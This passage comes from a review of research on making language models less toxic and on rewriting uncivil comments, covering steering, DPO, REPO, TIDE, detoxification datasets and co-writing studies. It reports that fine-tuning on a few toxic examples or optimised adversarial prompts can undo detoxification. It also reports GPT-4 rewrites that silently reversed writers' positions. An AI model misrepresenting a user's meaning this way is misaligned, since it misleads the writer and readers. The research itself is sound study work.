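Here p(w) is the base model's probability for the word w, p⁺(w) is the civil model's, p⁻(w) is the toxic model's, and α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose α is 1 and the base model gives "shut" a probability of 0.30 and "please" 0.10. The civil model gives them 0.02 and 0.40, and the toxic model gives them 0.20 and 0.10. Multiplying each base probability by the ratio of the civil probability to the toxic one lowers "shut" to 0.03 and raises "please" to 0.40. All other words, treated as one, get 0.60 × 0.58/0.70, or about 0.50. After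 rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, "shut" has about 0.03 and "please" about 0.43.

If the civil and toxic models assign a word the same probability, their ratio is 1 and has no effect on the word's score. Steering therefore preserves habits that civil and toxic commenters share, such as talking about politics. This is also why Liu and colleagues trained both models on comments from the same source, Jigsaw's Civil Comments. They trained the toxic model on about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had called toxic, and the civil model on 1.4 million that no rater had called toxic. They left out the disputed comments, which some raters but fewer than half had called toxic.

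Liu and colleagues tested 10,000 harmless prompts and, like Gehman and colleagues, measured toxicity by the worst of 25 continuations. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52 to 13 percent. They checked fluency using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, here a larger one. A perplexity of 25 means that predicting each word was on average as hard for the larger model as guessing among 25 equally likely words. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32, which suggests slightly odder text.

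Human raters noticed a much smaller improvement. They compared one continuation from each model and picked the steered one as less toxic only 10 percent more often than the unsteered one, and they found the two equally fluent. The two results are compatible because a single continuation from the unsteered model is usually harmless, which leaves little to improve. The human comparison is closer to what an ordinary user would experience.

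DExperts was trained on labels from human raters, so it is also less circular than Hartmann and colleagues suggest when they cite it as a method that used Perspective for both training and evaluation. But the raters followed Perspective's guidelines, so DExperts and Perspective still share a definition of toxicity and probably some of its flaws.

With only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, the method did about as well as the best earlier one. A forum with its own definition of incivility could label that many comments in a few days.

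*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) does without the extra models. It counts how often each word occurs in polite, neutral and impolite requests from Wikipedia, then scores the word by the logarithm of its odds in the target class minus the logarithm of its odds in the others. If "thanks" made up 1 percent of the words in polite requests and 0.2 percent elsewhere, its score would be about 1.6. A correction stops rare words from getting extreme scores. As the model writes, the method raises the probability of the highest-scoring words among those that are already plausible.

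An and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using GPT-4o to judge the tone. The output had the requested tone 77 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for DExperts and 57 percent for a written instruction. But its perplexity was also higher, at 26 compared with 16 for DExperts and 19 for the instruction. The comparison is unfair to written instructions because this version of Llama was not trained to follow them. A table of word counts also ignores word order, and Niu and Bansal note that the politeness of "please" depends on its position in the sentence. A reply full of "please" and "thanks" could pass GPT-4o's check and still sound like a reprimand.

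### Labels in plain language

Today's equivalent of the politeness label is an instruction in the prompt, such as "answer courteously". This works because developers fine-tune most models on requests paired with suitable responses (instruction tuning). Developers don't have to prepare a label for each tone, but the model may follow the instruction only loosely.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering on four open models, each with and without instruction tuning. Prompting and fine-tuning worked best for adding something to a text, such as the subject of carrots, but all three kinds of steering were better than either at removing toxicity. One possible reason is that the test prompts were designed to provoke toxic replies, and an instruction to be polite adds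 only a little text to counter the provocation.

The fine-tuning in this study used only 455 examples and 30 training steps, so the result doesn't show that thorough fine-tuning would fail. Macocco and colleagues chose highly toxic openings that happened to have a harmless continuation, reasoning that ordinary harmless text would teach the model nothing about how to respond to abuse.

### Training on preference pairs

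Niu and Bansal's reward method needs a classifier that scores every reply during training. Researchers still use such rewards, for example to train models that rewrite uncivil comments, but much of the recent work on toxicity uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋. The training minimises

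$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

where π_θ is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the pairs count. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero and σ gives 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the civil reply and halves that of the toxic one. With β at 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. Because the formula only compares probabilities with those of the original model, a reply gains nothing from having been likely all along.

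In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic and examined what had changed inside the model. GPT-2 generated both texts in each of their 24,576 preference pairs. The preferred text was its normal continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected text was a continuation steered toward toxicity. The steering used a simple classifier of GPT-2's internal activity, trained on 561,808 Jigsaw comments that people had labelled.

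On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average Perspective score fell from 0.45 to 0.21 after training. Some of the new continuations show how narrow the training target was. Before training, GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with a swear word. Afterwards it continued with "work". "A piece of work" is a milder insult, although in this case the rest of the continuation praised the person's work.

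DPO's effect can be explained in terms of neurons, the thousands of small units in each layer of a language model. Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, which it adds to the model's running representation of the text in proportion to how strongly the text activates it. Adding the list makes some words more likely. Lee and colleagues found neurons that promoted abuse, including one that made words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug" more likely.

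DPO barely changed these neurons. Tiny adjustments throughout the model altered the representation that reached them, so they activated less. The model learned to bypass its mechanism for toxic output without removing it, and Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic behaviour by activating the neurons again.

A second team that included Lee found that this account was too simple, because the bypass explains only part of the drop in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four original models and gave only the toxic neurons the activity they had after DPO. This achieved 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17 percent in Mistral 7B, and about 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest of the reduction came from small shifts across nearly all the neurons, including many that promote inoffensive words.

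In both studies, DPO barely changes a model's parameters, so it still follows that the model keeps its capacity for abuse. The second study suggests that this capacity is harder to remove than the first did, because there is no small group of neurons to delete.

### An attempt to erase the mechanism

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove the information that distinguishes toxic from civil text in a model's internal representations. Their method, REPO, uses the same kind of pairs as DPO. A small classifier predicts, word by word, whether a representation comes from the toxic or the civil continuation, while the language model trains to make the two indistinguishable. If it succeeds, the later steps that choose the next word have no information that identifies the text as abusive. A second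 part of the objective keeps the model's predictions on civil text close to those of the original, since the model could otherwise defeat the classifier by turning every representation into noise.

REPO's advantage over DPO was small in ordinary use. On provocative prompts, GPT-2 medium's average toxicity fell from 0.51 to 0.21 with REPO and 0.22 with DPO. The advantage grew when the researchers tried to undo the training. Further training on ten toxic examples raised the scores to 0.29 for REPO and 0.36 for DPO. On prompts optimised by a program to bring back the old behaviour, the REPO model stayed at 0.21 while the DPO model reached 0.66, worse than before detoxification. The gap on Gemma 2B was much narrower, with 0.22 for REPO and 0.27 for DPO.

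Ten examples restored part of the toxicity, so "erasure" overstates what the method did, although it did go deeper than DPO. In GPT-2 small, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 28.0 to 28.2, but on toxic continuations it rose from 18 to 71. The model had become much worse at predicting abuse, as intended. But a moderator's assistant has to recognise insults and sometimes quote them, and neither of the researchers' tests of general ability would show whether the model could still do so.

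### Finding a direction

Activation steering changes the model's activity while it writes, without changing its parameters. Lee and colleagues compared it with DPO. They took the direction in GPT-2's activity that best separated toxic from harmless comments and subtracted it at the last layer. Average toxicity fell from 0.45 to 0.25, about 85 percent of DPO's reduction, with almost the same perplexity.

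The usual way to find a direction is to run labelled texts through the model, record the activations at a chosen point, and subtract the average for toxic texts from the average for civil ones:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{civil}}-\bar h_{\text{toxic}},\qquad h' = h+\alpha v$$

Here h is the activation while the model is writing, h′ is the steered version, and α is the strength. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (2, 1) for civil texts and (0, 4) for toxic texts, then v is (2, −3). With a strength of 0.5, an activation of (1, 3) becomes (2, 1.5), which is much closer to the civil average.

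The direction captures every difference between the two sets of texts, including differences unrelated to civility, just as a classifier trained on the football tweets picked up their topic. Pairs of texts that say the same thing in two tones reduce this problem, because their content cancels out. The model's pretraining data also affects how cleanly the model separates the two tones.

A few hundred texts can be enough. Macocco and colleagues used 356 toxic and 379 harmless ones.

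The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that a program can extract automatically from only a plain-language description of a trait. Developers can also use such a direction to predict how strongly a reply will show the trait, by measuring the model's activations along it at the end of the prompt.

In *From Black Box to Controller*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steer with many small features instead of one direction. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They amplify the features that are active more often in texts with the desired quality than in texts without it. They applied this method to politeness, toxicity, and positive and negative sentiment.

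### Choosing where to steer

Where a model is steered matters as much as the steering direction. Developers often try each layer and keep the one with the strongest effect. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead choose among attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of them.

An established method, inference-time intervention, picks the attention heads whose activity best lets a simple classifier tell toxic from harmless text. But a head can carry information about toxicity without influencing what the model writes. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that each head's signal is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning the text would be toxic with the signal and harmless without it. They calculate this from recorded activations rather than by switching each head on and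 off, so the estimate depends on their statistical assumptions.

They steered 36 attention heads in Llama 3 8B and scored the output with Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. On prompts from a collection of toxic sentences with human-written civil versions, average toxicity fell from 0.48 to 0.36 with the new method and to 0.38 with the established one. Perplexity rose from 13.0 to 13.4 with the new method and to 15.0 with the established one. The difference in toxicity between the methods is smaller than the variation between test runs, so the better fluency is the stronger argument for choosing heads this way.

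Two people also rated 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced them. The toxic share was 24.0 percent without steering, 20.3 percent with the established method and 18.4 percent with the new one. With so few texts, the gap between the two methods is about one output.

Wang and colleagues also tried calculating a new direction for each prompt from the 256 most similar labelled examples, since different kinds of incivility, such as slurs and sneers, may need different corrections. On another set of prompts, this lowered toxicity from 0.183 to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. The reduction in toxicity seems too small to justify the higher perplexity and the delay of calculating each direction.

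### Setting the strength

Steering must be strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that it ruins the text. The following results from Wang and colleagues use the same collection of toxic sentences. GPT-4o mini rated fluency from 0 to 2.

| Model | Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
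| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | None | – | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

The lowest toxicity scores came from models that had almost stopped writing coherent English, so a paper that reported only toxicity could present the last row as a success. The right steering strength differs between models, as 5 was moderate for Llama but destructive for Mistral.

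*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) reports a similar limit for 50 behaviours, including personality traits and styles. As steering strength increased, the trait became more pronounced up to a point and then weakened. More training examples allowed stronger steering. How clearly the two groups of examples differed inside the model did not predict whether steering would work, so developers have to test the output.

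Stronger steering can make text much less fluent for little gain in the target attribute. When Chen and colleagues steered GPT-2 from negative openings toward positive sentiment, a steering strength of 0.6 made 98.4 percent of the continuations positive, with a perplexity of 34. Raising the strength to 2.1 increased the positive share to 99.2 percent and the perplexity to 126.

Perplexity can fail to detect the damage that steering does to text. One of the models that Macocco and colleagues steered toward carrots kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." Such repetition has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. Across their experiments, perplexity had no correlation with fluency as judged by a large language model. The ratio of distinct words to total words had a correlation of 0.81 with those judgments, and it takes very little computation.

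Macocco and colleagues also found that steering had much less effect on instruction-tuned models. Steering toward carrots mostly failed to divert these models from the prompt. Toxicity was a partial exception, since steering usually reduced it at least mildly. Steering would therefore probably change a chatbot's tone less than results from base models such as GPT-2 suggest.

### Steering through the input

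Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, steer by adjusting the embeddings of the words in the prompt. Their method, TIDE, needs no labelled texts of its own, only a toxicity score for each finished continuation. It works by trial and error:

1. The model continues the prompt, and Perspective scores the continuation.
2. If the score is 0.5 or more, the program makes several copies of the prompt's embeddings, adds a little random noise to each, and has the model continue all of them.
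3. It compares the new scores with the old one and estimates which change in the embeddings lowers toxicity fastest.
4. It moves the embeddings a small step that way and starts again.

The estimate in step three is

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

where X stands for the embeddings, Φ(X) for the toxicity of the resulting continuation, Uᵢ for the random noise in copy i, μ for its size and N for the number of copies. If some noise lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.6, the fraction is negative. The program then subtracts g, which moves the embeddings toward that noise. The changes are so small that each embedding is still closest to its original word, so the prompt reads exactly as before.

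Saglam and Kalogerias tested GPT-2 large on 1,199 provocative prompts, with three continuations each. They compared TIDE with DExperts, RAD (which uses a trained reward model to adjust next-word probabilities) and DeStein (a form of activation steering).

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
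| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| RAD (strongest setting) | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

The 0.3 percent is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE keeps going until Perspective's score drops below 0.5, the same threshold the researchers use to count a continuation as toxic. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge this advantage. They repeated the evaluation with Detoxify, and TIDE still had lower toxicity at similar perplexity. But Detoxify shares many of Perspective's flaws, so this check is only partly independent.

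DExperts did far worse here than in its original evaluation. These prompts were much more provocative, and the model was set to almost always choose the most probable word, which may leave DExperts less room to change the outcome. Detoxification figures from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model.

TIDE takes up to nine seconds per prompt, compared with about one for RAD. It will also need a new scorer once Perspective closes. In principle, the scorer could be a classifier for incivility or curiosity, since TIDE uses only its scores.

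### The tone of current assistants

Commercial assistants are usually instruction-tuned models further trained on preferences. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave. To influence tone with a written rule, a developer can put it in the prompt, give it to the people who write example replies, or have a person or another model use it to choose the better of two replies, which produces pairs for preference training.

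An incivility classifier can filter training examples or contribute to the reward, but an assistant could become courteous without one. If the people who compare replies tend to prefer the friendlier of two correct answers, preference training will make the model friendlier even if no rule or label covers tone.

Outsiders can learn from a published rule what tone a company intends, but not how many of the preference pairs differed in tone, who judged them, or how much weight a toxicity score had in the reward. The research on steering doesn't supply these details, because most of it uses GPT-2 and open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

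Outsiders can measure part of the answer for some open models. The developers of Qwen3 and SmolLM3 have released versions from before and after instruction tuning, which allowed Macocco and colleagues to compare them. Anyone can give both versions the same rude message and see how much of the courtesy was there before the later training. Only the company can run that comparison on a closed assistant.

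## Rewriting uncivil comments without losing their point

A model that rewrites a rude message has to keep the writer's point, unlike one that generates a reply. Given "are you really so stupid that you would defund this program?", it should return something like "Would you really defund this program?" "Thank you for your work on this program" is more courteous, but it drops the objection to defunding.

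Computer scientists call this task text detoxification, and they usually require the rewrite to be civil, read fluently, and mean the same as the original. Whether the meaning has stayed the same is the hardest of the three to measure.

### Training without pairs

The obvious way to train a rewriting model is to show it many rude comments, each paired with a civil version. Translation systems can learn from existing translations of books and speeches, but hardly anyone posts an insult and then a courteous version of the same remark, so someone has to write the civil versions for training.

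Paid workers sometimes lose the point of an uncivil comment when they rewrite it. *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers* (Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a comment that called a politician "the most incompetent buffoon ever elected", which a worker rewrote as "you could find out more about it."

Laugier and colleagues therefore trained a model without pairs. They split Civil Comments into sentences and used a classifier to pick out about 90,000 clearly toxic ones and 5.7 million clearly civil ones. They then fine-tuned an existing language model, T5, on two exercises:

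1. The program hides about 15 percent of a sentence's words and tells the model whether the sentence was toxic or civil. The model has to restore the original, which teaches it the vocabulary of each register.
2. The model rewrites a toxic sentence as a civil one, then tries to recover the original from its own rewrite. It also does this in the other direction. If the rewrite has lost the subject of the sentence, the model can't get back to where it started.

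Some of the results are good, such as "Blaming trudeau and the government is just stupid" becoming "blaming trudeau and the liberal government is just wrong". But "dubya was a moron", about George W. Bush, became "dubya was a republican". The second exercise doesn't rule out such a change in meaning, because a model could pass it by learning to turn "republican" back into "moron".

### Paying for pairs

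Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, made it affordable to collect pairs of toxic sentences and human-written rewrites by splitting the work into three small jobs. One worker rewrote a toxic sentence, others judged whether the meaning was the same, and others checked the rewrite for offensive language. The rewriter was paid only if the rewrite passed both checks. The team got acceptable rewrites for 12,610 of 21,000 toxic sentences, at a total cost of about $812.

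Workers could also decline to rewrite a sentence, for instance on the grounds that removing the offence would change its meaning. This reason is close to Rossini's distinction between incivility and intolerance. Logacheva and colleagues considered it impossible to rewrite a sentence that described Wikipedia as "nothing but a bunch of American racists", which has no content apart from the accusation.

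Other teams have had to discard even more. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) describes a dataset of rewrites meant to keep the emotional polarity of the original. Annotators accepted or corrected 1,567 rewrites by a language model and discarded 2,856 sentences as too toxic. Results on such datasets therefore apply to comments that have a point apart from the insult, which may be a minority of the toxic comments on some sites.

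The workers for *ParaDetox* usually changed little, averaging 1.36 edits per sentence. But they also corrected typing errors and made colloquial phrases more formal without being asked to. Some replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A model trained on these pairs could learn to avoid unpleasant subjects as well as insults.

Logacheva and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, BART, on the pairs. Researchers then judged its rewrites of 200 sentences, along with rewrites from earlier methods trained without pairs.

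| Method | Civil | Same meaning | Fluent | All three | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swear words | 78.5% | 44.5% | 36.5% | 21% | 0.46 |
| CondBERT (replaces toxic words) | 93.5% | 25.0% | 61.5% | 15% | 0.62 |
| ParaGeDi (steers a paraphrasing model) | 93.0% | 41.5% | 87.0% | 37% | 0.62 |
| BART trained on pairs | 83.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% | 76% | 0.68 |

The model trained on pairs was less reliably civil than CondBERT and ParaGeDi, but it kept the meaning far better. CondBERT turned "your types of examples are idiotic" into "your types of examples are very interesting", which is civil and fluent but reverses the criticism. These methods got almost the same automatic score, which combines classifiers for the same three requirements. The 76 percent is probably a little high, because the team had removed from the test set any sentences that nobody could detoxify.

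### The TextDetox competition

Several of the same researchers now run a detoxification competition called TextDetox. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, report results for 15 languages, with 600 toxic sentences in each. Finding sentences to rewrite was again difficult. The Japanese annotator considered 3,488 candidates to get 600 pairs, and rejected most of the others because the whole text was toxic.

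The competition's main score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1, for civility, similarity and fluency. In the nine languages with training pairs, human rewrites averaged 0.854 and the best system 0.685. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes from the competition that automatic methods are still far from the human level, especially in languages with little training data.

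That conclusion depends heavily on the score. Part of the similarity score measures how closely a rewrite matches the human one, so a system loses points for choosing different but equally good words, while the human rewrites presumably get full marks because they are compared with themselves. The baseline is also well above zero, since a program that returned every toxic sentence unchanged averaged 0.475.

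Dementieva and colleagues also scored the entries with language models, including one they fine-tuned on people's judgements of earlier rewrites. By this measure, the gap in the nine languages nearly disappeared, with human rewrites scoring 0.822 and the best system 0.812. The best systems beat the human rewrites in five languages, including English, where they scored 0.893 against 0.846. In Tatar, the human rewrites scored higher, at 0.724 against 0.611.

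The second measure seems fairer to the systems, but the language models' fluency ratings all agreed poorly with people's, with correlations below 0.35. The safest conclusion is that the best systems are close to paid annotators at rewriting single sentences in widely used languages, but clearly behind them in some other languages.

### Fourteen kinds of flaw

Many bad contributions to a debate can't be fixed by replacing a single word. In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) rewrote whole arguments using a model that could add and delete content.

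They used a corpus of 2,191 arguments from reviews, discussion forums and question-and-answer forums. Three raters had checked each argument for 14 kinds of flaw, and 1,182 of the arguments counted as inappropriate. The flaws fall into four groups:

- toxic emotions, such as excessive or deceptive emotional appeals
- missing commitment, which means that the writer isn't serious or isn't open to other views
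- missing intelligibility, which covers unclear meaning and confused reasoning
- other problems, such as bad spelling

Inappropriateness is therefore broader than incivility. It includes courteous arguments that make no sense and clear arguments whose authors refuse to consider the other side.

No civil versions of these arguments existed, so the researchers used reinforcement learning from classifiers' scores. They started with an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, asked it to rewrite arguments, and trained it to increase this reward:

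$$R=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)a-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the original argument, y is the rewrite, s is their similarity in meaning, a is the appropriateness of the rewrite, and α is the weight on similarity. The last term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the trained model's probability for the rewrite, π, rises above the starting model's, π₀.

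Suppose the original is the tweet about the program. Rewrite A is "Are you really foolish enough to defund this program?" Rewrite B is "There are many views on this program's budget, and I would like to hear yours." With invented but plausible scores, and leaving out the penalty, the rewards are:

| Rewrite | Similarity | Appropriateness | Reward with equal weights | Reward with 0.6 on similarity |
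|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.56 |

With equal weights, training favours B, which has dropped the objection to defunding the program. Raising the weight on similarity from 0.5 to 0.6 makes training favour A, which keeps the objection but is still rude. The preference switches at a weight of about 0.52, so a small change in the weight can determine whether the model learns to keep the writer's objection.

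The penalty can also change which reward is higher. If training has made B ten times as probable as it was at the start, and β is 0.02, the penalty for B is 0.02 × log 10, or about 0.046. With equal weights, B's reward drops to 0.579. If A's probability hasn't changed, A now has the higher reward.

### What readers preferred

Ziegenbein and colleagues trained four models with different reward weights and compared them with the untrained starting model and with five people they hired to rewrite the same arguments. The weights listed in the paper don't fit its formula, where a weight of 1 would mean similarity alone, not appropriateness alone, so the table names each model by the term that dominated its reward.

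The first two columns of results come from classifiers. The other three come from human readers, who scored the rewrites from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. The comparisons gave each method an average rank from 1 (best) to 6.

| Rewriter | Made appropriate | Similarity | Readers: appropriateness | Readers: same meaning | Readers: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness only | 96.0% | 0.253 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
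| Mostly appropriateness | 93.3% | 0.359 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Equal weights | 82.7% | 0.471 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Mostly similarity | 37.3% | 0.808 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Starting model | 62.1% | 0.620 | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| People | 77.3% | 0.391 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

Among the four trained models, the more appropriate a model's rewrites were, the less similar they were to the original arguments. The model with no reward for similarity kept almost none of the original wording, but readers liked it best. They ranked it first for 45 percent of the arguments, compared with 20 percent for the human rewriters.

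The equal-weights model scored best overall in the automatic evaluation, but readers' scores don't support that result. Training raised the share of arguments that the classifiers accepted from 62.1 to 82.7 percent. Readers rated the trained model's rewrites as slightly less appropriate than the starting model's and much less faithful. They ranked the trained model's rewrites slightly higher in direct comparisons, so the training had some benefit. But classifiers trained on the same corpus supplied both the reward and the evaluation, so part of the 20-point gain may be illusory in the same way as earlier results based on Perspective.

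Readers' enthusiasm for the first model is also easy to explain. The researchers had told them about appropriateness and asked them to judge the rewrites by overall quality and appropriateness, and readers who never held the original opinion had little reason to mind if a rewrite lost it. Readers also agreed only modestly with one another, with a correlation of 0.31.

Some readers noticed that the model had changed the writer's position. Sometimes it replaced a single word, such as "not" with "is", and sometimes it added counterarguments and a conclusion that different points of view were relevant. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe such cases as rare, and more of a problem for short arguments. They found these cases by reading a sample of comments that readers had volunteered, so the true rate is unknown.

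The reward makes both errors likely. Lack of openness is one of the 14 flaws, so adding a sentence about the value of other views can raise the appropriateness score even if the writer has no doubts. Replacing one small word in a long argument can reverse the conclusion but probably has little effect on a similarity score.

The researchers did not ask the original writers whether the rewrites still expressed their views. They prioritized readers because readers are the ones inappropriate content may harm. They also acknowledge that changing people's text without their agreement is ethically doubtful, and they do not yet recommend the system for real use.

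### Edits that a writer can refuse

A full rewrite mixes useful changes with harmful ones, so the writer cannot easily accept only the useful ones. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to suggest separate edits within sentences, which the writer can accept or reject one at a time.

They also changed how the reward treats meaning. Each edit has to pass three tests: the sentence must stay similar in meaning, it must stay fluent, and the pattern of additions and deletions must resemble human editing. The researchers developed the tests mainly from a collection of 172,692 human edits to Wikipedia, news articles and scientific papers. The program then applies only the edits that pass and scores the appropriateness of the result. The reward is

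$$R=\alpha\,r_{\text{argument}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{edit}}$$

where r_argument is that appropriateness score and r_edit is the share of edits that passed. If three of four edits pass and the edited argument scores 0.6, the reward with equal weights is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.675.

In the earlier reward, high appropriateness could make up for low similarity, which is how rewrite B won. Here the program rejects any edit that changes the meaning too much, so that edit can't raise the appropriateness score. The new model produced more human-like edits than the earlier models did, and after several rounds of editing its arguments were nearly as appropriate as full rewrites.

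This is a better design for a writing tool, but it has two likely weak points. A similarity test on one sentence could still pass an edit that removes "not". Each new round also starts from the edited text rather than the original, so small changes in meaning could add up.

### Asking the writers

In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) asked people about rewrites of their own comments. They had 103 people in India and the United States reply to homophobic and Islamophobic threads from Reddit. About half wrote alone. The others wrote a draft, chose instructions such as "Use polite and respectful tone", and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite it. They could then accept, edit or reject the suggestion, or ask for another.

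People accepted 62 percent of the suggestions, edited 9 percent, rejected 13 percent and asked for a new version of 11 percent. When they used the model's text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.18 in the draft to 0.08 in the final comment, and the length grew from 49 to 73 words. Other participants judged comments written with GPT-4's help more constructive than those written without it in 64 percent of comparisons.

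Of the writers who used the model, 82 percent were satisfied with their comments and 76 percent felt that the comments were their own. Among those who wrote alone, the figures were 77 and 79 percent, and the differences could be due to chance.

Participants complained about the meaning of the rewrites as well as their style. One Indian participant had written in favour of protecting LGBTQ people's rights but against legalising same-sex marriage, and GPT-4 produced a comment in favour of legalising it. Another had called Muslims "hardcore", which GPT-4 changed to "deep-seated religious commitment". The same participant wanted to abolish an exemption for Muslims in marriage law, but GPT-4 rewrote the comment as a proposal to put the exemption into the law.

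These errors happened even though the prompt gave GPT-4 the writer's general position on the issue. They affected mixed positions more than extreme ones, perhaps because a label such as "supports" or "opposes" does not describe a mixed position well. In a separate experiment, GPT-4 also chose a comment that sought a middle ground over one that argued for a position in 84 percent of pairs, compared with 68 percent for people. Newer models may preserve a writer's meaning better.

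Automatic measures would have missed much of this. The drafts and final comments averaged 0.87 out of 1 on a common measure of similarity in meaning, which Shahid and colleagues take as a sign that the rewrites generally kept the writers' meaning. That may be true on average, but an average can't show whether a particular rewrite reversed someone's view on marriage law.

Toxicity scores can get worse when people correct a model's rewrite. When people edited GPT-4's suggestions, the average toxicity score rose from 0.08 to 0.11 and the text became much less positive. Only about ten suggestions were edited, but some of the writers said they were restoring what they had meant. Training a system on the toxicity score alone would teach it to avoid those corrections.

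A writer's acceptance of a rewrite doesn't prove that it's accurate either. One Muslim participant accepted neutral suggestions while replying to an Islamophobic thread because they worried that their own views might be "too biased to meet the appropriate criteria". A study that counted only accepted rewrites would record this as a success. It would be better to ask writers separately whether the rewrite is more civil, whether they would post it, and whether it still says what they meant.

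A faithful rewrite can still be intolerant. If GPT-4 had kept the first Indian participant's meaning, it would have produced a courteous argument for denying gay couples the right to marry. If developers don't want their model to write that, the model should decline to help. A polite comment with the opposite opinion misleads the writer and, if the writer posts it without noticing the change, its readers.

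## Choosing the text a model is trained on

Developers can choose which texts a model learns from, which addresses rudeness at an earlier stage than steering a generator or rewriting uncivil text. The simplest method is to score every text for incivility with a classifier and remove those above a cut-off.

A filter meant to remove uncivil text can remove mostly civil text. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 texts are uncivil, and a filter catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It removes 90 uncivil texts and 495 civil ones, so about 85 percent of the removed texts are civil. The filter still lowers the uncivil share from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, leaving 10 uncivil texts among the remaining 9,415.

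A filter's mistakes usually aren't spread evenly across the civil texts. If they were, losing 5 percent of those texts would matter little. Suppose 200 of the civil texts are in African American English, and the filter has the false alarm rates that Sap and colleagues measured for a classifier of abusive tweets: 26.0 percent for that dialect and 4.5 percent for White-aligned English. It would remove 52 of the 200 texts and about 437 of the other 9,700. The total loss would still be about 5 percent, but the model would lose about a quarter of its examples of African American English.

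### Filters and labels in open models

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) divides filters for pretraining text into those that use web addresses, word lists or classifiers. The best-known word-list filter is the one used for C4, a widely used collection of web pages. C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, which catches swearing but little else. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a search for offensive words marked only 0.01 percent of C4's documents as toxic, while a classifier marked 5.75 percent. The classifier's figure may be too high, because one flagged sentence made a whole document count as toxic, so long documents had many chances of being flagged by mistake.

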